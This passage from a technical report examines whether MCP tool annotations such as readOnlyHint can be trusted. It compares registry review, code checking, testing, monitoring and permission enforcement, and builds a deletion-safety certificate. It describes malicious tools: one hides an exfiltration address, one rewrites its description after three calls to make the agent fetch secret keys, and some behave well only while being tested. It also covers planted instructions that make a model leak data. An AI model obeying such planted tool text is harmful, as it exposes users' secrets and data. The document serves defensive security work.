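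**A directory review.** OpenAI checks more before it lists a plugin in its directory. Its *Submit plugins* requires a verified individual or business identity, and values for `readOnlyHint`, `openWorldHint` and `destructiveHint` on every MCP tool. In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes the error message that the submission form shows unless all three fields are set to true or false.

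Compulsory fields may lead unsure developers to guess. MCP applies cautious defaults when a field is missing, so a developer who isn't sure can safely leave it empty, whereas OpenAI's form requires a value. This requirement will increase the number of annotated tools, but the annotations will be more accurate only if somebody checks them.

OpenAI does reject plugins over wrong annotation values. Its guidelines allow `readOnlyHint` only on a tool that retrieves or lists data and changes nothing outside the conversation, which is clearer than MCP's reference to the tool's "environment". They also list incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, another forum thread, quotes a rejection in which OpenAI stated that some annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior" and asked the developer to justify each value.

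It is less clear what the reviewers check the annotations against. The justification comes from the publisher, so it is another self-declaration. OpenAI also asks for the server's address and, where necessary, a demonstration login, so its reviewers could call the tools. But in *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer whose submission kept failing its test cases reports finding no log entries showing that anyone had tested the server. This is one person's account and may not be typical. The rejections show that OpenAI catches some wrong labels, but not how many it misses.

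Reviewers and users may also disagree about what a label means. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a forum member advises marking a tool that generates or retrieves a checkout link as read-only, reasoning that it doesn't create or change data. But if the payment service stores a new checkout session for every link, the tool does create data, and the label would be false under the strict definition in MCP's C# library. A company that relies on someone else's review therefore needs to know which definition the reviewer used.

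An auditor who read the code of `merge_duplicates` would see that it deletes an entry, whatever its publisher had declared. An audit would also have exposed the extra recipient in `postmark-mcp`, but only if it had covered version 1.0.16. Software can do part of the work of comparing code with declarations, but a person still has to judge unclear cases. For a remote server, an outside auditor needs the publisher's cooperation to see the code, and must then establish that the server runs that same code.

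### Can a vetted registry turn hints into evidence?

Few companies have the resources to audit every tool they use, but one reviewer could audit tools for many companies. Stacklok (2026), which sells software for managing MCP servers and maintains a curated registry of them, argues that such a registry can act as a "trust broker" for annotations.

Stacklok's registry distributes servers as container images, which package a program with what it needs to run. When a customer deploys one, Stacklok computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the image, looks for signatures and checks that the image was built from the expected source code. Craig McLuckie, Stacklok's chief executive, proposes also comparing each annotation with the source code. Customers could then let read-only tools from the registry run automatically and keep the cautious defaults for all other servers.

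McLuckie calls this the natural next step, but according to the Q&A at the end of the same post, annotation accuracy has already been verified for servers in the registry. The post gives no error rate and doesn't describe how accuracy was checked. A customer would have to ask Stacklok which statement is right before writing it into a certificate.

The argument itself is sound for software that the customer runs. If the reviewer records the fingerprint, the host can confirm that it is running the version that somebody examined. A publisher who adds a line to copy every email changes the fingerprint, and the review no longer applies. The certificate's condition would become:

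```
tool counts as read-only = an accepted reviewer has confirmed it
                           AND the running version is the reviewed version
                           AND the reviewer has not withdrawn the result
```

A host can't establish the second line for a tool on the publisher's own server, because it never sees the image.

Reviews also have to keep up with releases. If each review takes weeks, customers must either stay on an old version, perhaps with known faults, or use a new one that nobody has checked. The choice is harder when the new version contains an urgent security fix, because waiting for the review leaves the vulnerability open.

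We can estimate how thorough the reviewer must be from the illustrative numbers used earlier for Bayes' rule. When dishonest publishers supplied 20 per cent of destructive tools, 3.7 per cent of the tools declared read-only were destructive. A reviewer who caught nine in ten of these and passed every correct label would reduce the figure to about 0.4 per cent. The chance of at least one destructive tool among twenty would fall from 53 to about 7 per cent. The reviewer would still have to catch more than 99.7 per cent of the false labels to reach the risk below 0.01 per cent needed for a customer record worth 500 euros.

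The reviewer's mistakes would also be correlated. If Stacklok considered checkout links read-only, it would probably judge every such tool the same way, and all its customers would have the same gap in their certificates. A respected registry would also attract dishonest publishers, since one successful deception would give them access to many customers' systems.

A reviewer's incentives matter for the same reason as a publisher's. Reviewers paid by publishers lose income when they reject them, so reviewers paid by users have more reason to find errors. Stacklok markets itself to the organisations that use the servers, which is the better arrangement, although these customers can penalise a reviewer only for the errors they discover.

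McLuckie writes that customers can use vetted annotations "with confidence", but doesn't say who would bear the loss if one is wrong. The official registry offers no guarantee about its moderation. If the company's certificate depends on an outside review, the contract should identify the reviewed version, define "read-only", set a deadline for reporting a withdrawn result, and name the party that pays when an approved tool deletes a customer's record. Without these terms, the company bears the whole risk of the reviewer's mistakes and may not learn of them until after a record has been deleted.

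## Can a runtime check or enforce a declaration instead of believing it?

A company that doesn't want to depend on a publisher or an outside reviewer can compare the tool's code with the declaration, or run the tool and watch its effects. It can also withhold the permissions the tool would need to break the declaration. Reading the code and testing the tool catch many bad tools but miss some, whereas withholding permissions protects the customer records even from a tool that nobody has examined.

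### Comparing the code with the description

Shi and colleagues used their program DCIChecker to find that 11.2 per cent of tool descriptions don't match the code. DCIChecker first gathers the code behind each tool. It recognises four common ways of registering a tool in Python and extracts the tool's name, input schema, description and the function that handles a call. That function often calls others, so DCIChecker follows calls within the project up to three levels deep. If `merge_duplicates` calls a function that calls `remove_entry`, DCIChecker would include the code that deletes the entry. It also lists sensitive operations, such as making web requests and reading environment variables, where programs often keep passwords.

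A language model then compares this code with the description. Its answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, so DCIChecker asks in separate prompts whether the two are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers agree, including on the type of problem, DCIChecker accepts them. Otherwise, a third prompt has the model compare the reasons given for each answer and decide. In the team's test, 153 of the 400 real tools needed this third prompt.

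| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Is it inconsistent?" only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the checker flags. When the model only had to confirm consistency, it missed more than half of the problems.

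The recall of 97.5 per cent is too optimistic for ordinary use because of how the team chose the 400 tools. DCIChecker had already called 200 of them consistent and 200 inconsistent. People found 5 misses in the first group and 8 false alarms in the second, so DCIChecker had caught 192 of 197 inconsistent tools. In the full collection, however, it called 15,123 tools consistent and only 1,907 inconsistent. If it missed problems at the same rate there (5 in 200), it overlooked about 378 inconsistent tools. About 1,831 of its 1,907 alarms would be correct, which gives

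recall ≈ 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83 per cent

Five misses are few to calculate from, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 68 and 94 per cent.

A company that plans to use only tools that pass the check should care most about the 2.5 per cent of passed tools with inconsistent descriptions. If the errors are independent, a set of twenty passed tools has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such tool. Most of these inconsistencies wouldn't lead to a deleted record, but the check can't rule out that one would.

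A similar program for annotations could check whether the code can modify anything, which is a narrower task than checking whether a paragraph describes the code fully. It might work better, because in artificial test cases DCIChecker found 39 of 40 undisclosed changes to stored data or settings, but only 26 of 40 descriptions that were too vague.

### Where reading the code falls short

A dishonest publisher can write code that is hard to read. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious server that appears to look up places on Google Maps. Its code stores the address of a different machine as two lists of numbers, which it converts into characters and joins, so searching the code for that address would find nothing. A publisher could also make the server download more code after it starts. DCIChecker's error rates come from ordinary published servers, so they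 probably don't apply to publishers trying to defeat it.

Code written in good faith can also break a declaration if it contains a security flaw. Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 81 per cent of them, untrusted input could reach an operation that an attacker could misuse. One server converted web pages into text but checked only that the address wasn't empty, so an attacker could make it fetch private pages from the network it ran on. A contributor later added a filter to block private addresses, but a user pointed out that known ways around such filters still worked.

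`find_customer` could have a similar flaw. If it copies the customer's name directly into a database query, an attacker might submit a "name" that contains a deletion command. The developer meant the tool to be read-only, and described and annotated it that way. DCIChecker doesn't check for general vulnerabilities of this kind.

Security scanners can check MCP servers, but their results are unreliable. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran eight scanners on 37,288 servers. Of these, 96.9 per cent were flagged by at least one scanner, but none were flagged by all eight. A company that accepted only unflagged servers would have 1,159 to choose from.

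Reviewers then examined 685 alerts on 100 of the flagged servers and confirmed 276 (40 per cent). The paper's figure of 45.5 per cent is an average of the scanners' individual rates. Some of the rejected alerts may be real, because the reviewers also rejected those they couldn't verify. Many false alarms arose because scanners treated an ability as a vulnerability. Some scanners, for instance, reported leaked credentials just because a tool had an input field named "token".

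The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that a server is safe. Chen and colleagues tested the scanners on 38 servers with publicly documented vulnerabilities. The best scanner found 26 of the 35 vulnerable servers it processed. Another, whose alerts had been correct in 31 of 32 cases, found none of 35. Newer scanners may do better. *FlowGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 for command injection and 0.94 for file access, where F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

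### How much does a clean test show?

The company can run the tool on a copy of its database and compare the records before and after each call. This check doesn't require reading the code or relying on the tool's replies. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of software that runs tools for agents, similarly records every simulated write and delivery in a ledger instead of relying on a task's reported status.

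Suppose a tool wrongly deletes something in a fraction p of its calls. The probability that n independent test calls all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still have a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean calls, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the tool fails in no more than about 3 per cent of calls. After 1,000, the limit is 0.3 per cent. In the earlier example, protecting a customer record worth 500 euros required a risk below 0.01 per cent, which would take about 30,000 clean calls to show.

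Baheri and Wei's method allowed a chance of 6.4 per cent after 1,000 clean calls, which is much more cautious than the 3/n rule. This is because their formula has to work for any mixture of outcomes in the logs and for many combinations of situation and call at once, while the 3/n rule applies to a single tool that has never failed in testing.

The rule also assumes that the test calls resemble the real ones. If the copied database contains no duplicates, `merge_duplicates` can pass 1,000 tests without deleting anything. A tool that archives old entries on the first day of each month would pass tests run on any other day. The rule assumes that the calls are independent too, so repeating one lookup 1,000 times is little better than doing it once.

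Above all, the server has to behave the same way when nobody is testing it. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool that changes its description after the third call and then tells the agent to retrieve secret keys, which three test calls wouldn't reveal. With a remote server, the publisher may also recognise the tester's account or network address and make the server behave well only for the tester.

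A remote server may disappear after it has been tested. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found that 41.6 per cent of the MCP servers he had confirmed on the public internet disappeared within three days. A server that disappears hasn't necessarily changed, but if another server replaces it, the old test results don't apply to the replacement.

### What a monitor can see, and when

After testing ends and the tool goes into use, a monitor can watch every real call. Where the company puts the monitor determines what it can observe.

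| Position of the monitor | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Between host and server | Arguments and replies | Whatever the server does in between |
| Around a local server | Files, processes and outgoing connections | What happens at a remote service |
| In the company's database | Every query, including deletions | What happens to data after a tool reads it |

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a monitor of the second kind, which records the requests that a local server sends to outside services, including their parameters. Someone reading such a log could have seen the extra recipient that `postmark-mcp` added to every email, but only after at least one copy had reached the publisher.

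Some monitors can stop a call before it runs. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, includes MCP-Guard, a program that sits between the host and the server. It checks messages for known attack patterns, then uses a trained classifier for subtler attacks and a language model for uncertain cases. But a monitor that checks only messages can't tell in advance whether `find_customer` will just read J. Martin's record or also archive old records, because the request is the same in both cases.

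### Taking away the ability

In all these cases, the company tries to predict what a tool will do or notice what it has done. Enforcement instead uses a control outside the tool to make the forbidden effect impossible, whatever the tool's code contains or its publisher has declared. The March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog recommends network controls or a sandbox, rather than an annotation, for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

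For the customer records, the natural control is the database's own system of permissions. In the widely used database PostgreSQL, an administrator could create an account for tools like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE tool_read LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO tool_read;
```

`SELECT` is the right to read. The account has no right to delete, so the database rejects any deletion request made through it, including the command hidden in a customer's name.

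PostgreSQL has a setting that makes new connections read-only, but the connected program can switch it off, so the protection has to come from the account's permissions. Accounts can also run stored functions by default, and some functions run with their creator's rights. The administrator must therefore revoke the account's access to any function that could change customer records.

A company can restrict a local tool's access to files and the network in the same way. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container, an isolated environment where the server can write only to designated folders, connect only to approved addresses, and use none of the credentials stored on the host machine. But *My Credentials, Please* (2026), which tests whether tools can reach files outside their proper scope, points out that a tool may still be able to read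 a credential file outside its working folder if the file is among the system files the tool needs to run.

A host can treat a declaration as a request for permissions. If a publisher declares a tool read-only, the host gives it only the right to read. A tool that only reads works normally, but any attempt to write fails, whether the false label was deliberate or a mistake. The publisher gains nothing from a false `readOnlyHint: true`, because it only reduces the tool's permissions.

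### A test of derived and enforced permissions

Bühler and colleagues built and tested such a system, AgentBound. Each server has a *manifest*, a file that lists the abilities the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. Before the server starts, the user approves the specific folders and addresses it can use. A container then blocks access to everything else, and the server's code doesn't have to change.

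Few servers have manifests, so the team used language models to write them from the source code. One model wrote five drafts for each server and another combined them. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 popular servers, deciding whether each server needed each of 17 abilities. The automatic manifests agreed with 787 of these 816 decisions, or 96.4 per cent, and matched all 17 decisions for 28 servers. Many of the abilities are rare, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

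In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the models had left out an ability. Such an omission may stop a tool from working but doesn't make it more dangerous. In the other six, the models gave a server more access than the researchers thought necessary.

The team also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and reports that 80.9 per cent were accurate. That figure seems to be based on the 21 developers who gave a verdict, of whom 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it. Another four were still discussing it, and about three-quarters of the developers never replied.

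To test enforcement, the researchers first wrote a server that steals a secret login key. Without AgentBound, the theft succeeded. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere, and with file access restricted it couldn't read the key at all. They then ran four servers from a public collection of attacks:

| Server | Attack | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Contacts a hidden address | Yes |
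| Weather | Changes the address it contacts | Yes |
| Time | Tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool | No |
| WeChat | Lets an attacker insert database commands | No |

AgentBound failed in the last two cases because the attacks used only permitted access. The cryptocurrency tool was allowed to make transfers, and the WeChat server needed access to its database. In tests on ten other vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped the attacks on six and failed on three, while the result for the tenth depended on the attack method. The protection added less than a millisecond to an ordinary operation and a few hundred milliseconds to server startup.

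The test covered only a few servers, and the researchers had written or checked the manifests by hand, so it shows how well the container enforces a good manifest. A manifest derived from malicious code could include the abilities that the attack needs, so somebody must still ask why a weather tool's manifest includes reading files.

AgentBound's implementation also has weak points. It installs a server's package before restricting the network, so a malicious installation script might send out any data already in the container. It also converts each approved website name into an IP address, which many unrelated websites can share. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in Docker, the container software they use, could let an attacker escape the container.

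### What can a host enforce on a remote server?

A host can't put a remote server in a container, because the server runs on its publisher's machine. The host controls only the data it sends and the permissions it grants. Those controls can still be enough to protect the customer records if they are in the company's own database. If the company gives a remote `find_customer` the `tool_read` account, the database will reject a deletion just as it would from a local tool.

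The company can't stop the publisher from keeping a copy of everything that `find_customer` reads. It can only limit what the tool can read, for example by giving the account access to names and order numbers but not telephone numbers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, also recommends credentials that expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

If the records are on the publisher's own system, the publisher also enforces the permissions. A careful publisher may offer a read-only login, but the company has to trust the publisher to apply that limit. Padilla reports that 91.8 per cent of the internet-facing servers he tested didn't use OAuth, the common standard for granting a program such limited access to an account.

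An orchestrator that delegates work to an A2A agent is in the same position. It can't see how a travel agent works, but it could limit spending with a prepaid card that holds 1,500 euros. After the 900-euro flight, the prepaid card would not cover the 700-euro hotel, so the agent would stay within the budget whatever its agent card claimed about its skills. The flight would still be non-refundable, because the limit controls how much the agent spends, not what it buys.

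### The completed certificate

The company can now support its guarantee without assuming that any annotation is true. No third-party tool receives an account that can delete or change records. When a record has to go, a small program written by the company shows it to an employee and deletes it after approval. The certificate then looks like this:

```
guarantee:  the assistant deletes no customer record
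            without a person's approval

evidence:   E1  third-party tools reach the database
                only through the account tool_read
            E2  tool_read cannot change or delete records,
                directly or through a stored function

demands:    D1  the database enforces its permissions
            D2  the company's deletion program deletes
                only records that a person has approved

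guarantee holds if E1 AND E2 AND D1 AND D2
```

E2 covers changes as well as deletions because a tool that overwrites every field with blanks has destroyed the record in all but name.

The host can check both pieces of evidence before the first call. For E1, it starts each local server in a container that holds only the password for `tool_read`, and it gives remote servers no other account. For E2, it reads the account's permissions from the database, then confirms that an attempt to delete a dummy record through the account fails. If an administrator later widens the permissions, the company should also end all running sessions. If either check fails, the host offers no third-party database tools, much as the baler falls back to its constrained mode.

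The host now uses the annotation only to select tools. It offers the model the database tools marked `readOnlyHint: true` and leaves out the rest, most of which would fail with a read-only account anyway.

Suppose `merge_duplicates` is still wrongly marked read-only, and an employee asks the assistant to sort out the two entries for J. Martin. The host offers the tool, the model requests it, and no dialog appears. The server then tries to delete an entry, but the database rejects the request. The employee sees an error message, and both entries survive. The database's log shows that a tool marked read-only tried to delete something, so the company can remove the tool and look more closely at the publisher's other tools.

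This evidence passes the five tests that the annotation failed. The right to delete has an exact meaning in the database, and the company's administrator is responsible for granting it. A new version of the tool has the same permissions as the old one. The restriction applies to whatever program uses the account, even if two tools have the same name. If a tool tries to violate this restriction, the database rejects the request and records it.

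The drawback is that the company has to write and maintain the deletion program, and `merge_duplicates` can no longer finish its work alone. The company must also get D1 and D2 right. A flaw in the database or the deletion program could still lose a record, but these are far fewer things to examine than every version of every tool.

### What the certificate leaves unproved

The guarantee covers deletion but not disclosure. `find_customer` can still place a phone number in the model's context, and a planted instruction can still cause the model to send it out through `fetch_page`. The company had wanted to require approval for `fetch_page` once a session had read customer data, but no annotation identified the tools that return such data. Under the new arrangement, only tools with the `tool_read` account can read the database, so the host can apply the rule after any of them has run.

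Even with this rule, the company can't prove that the data stays inside. The remote version of `find_customer` has the records as soon as it reads them, before the host has anything to block. An employee may also approve a call to `fetch_page` without noticing the telephone number at the end of the address.

A tool with a read-only account can still return false answers. A faulty or malicious `find_customer` could report that J. Martin's entry is an empty duplicate, and the employee might then approve its deletion. The guarantee would still hold because a person had approved the deletion. To protect against this, the deletion program should read the entry directly from the database and show that version to the employee.
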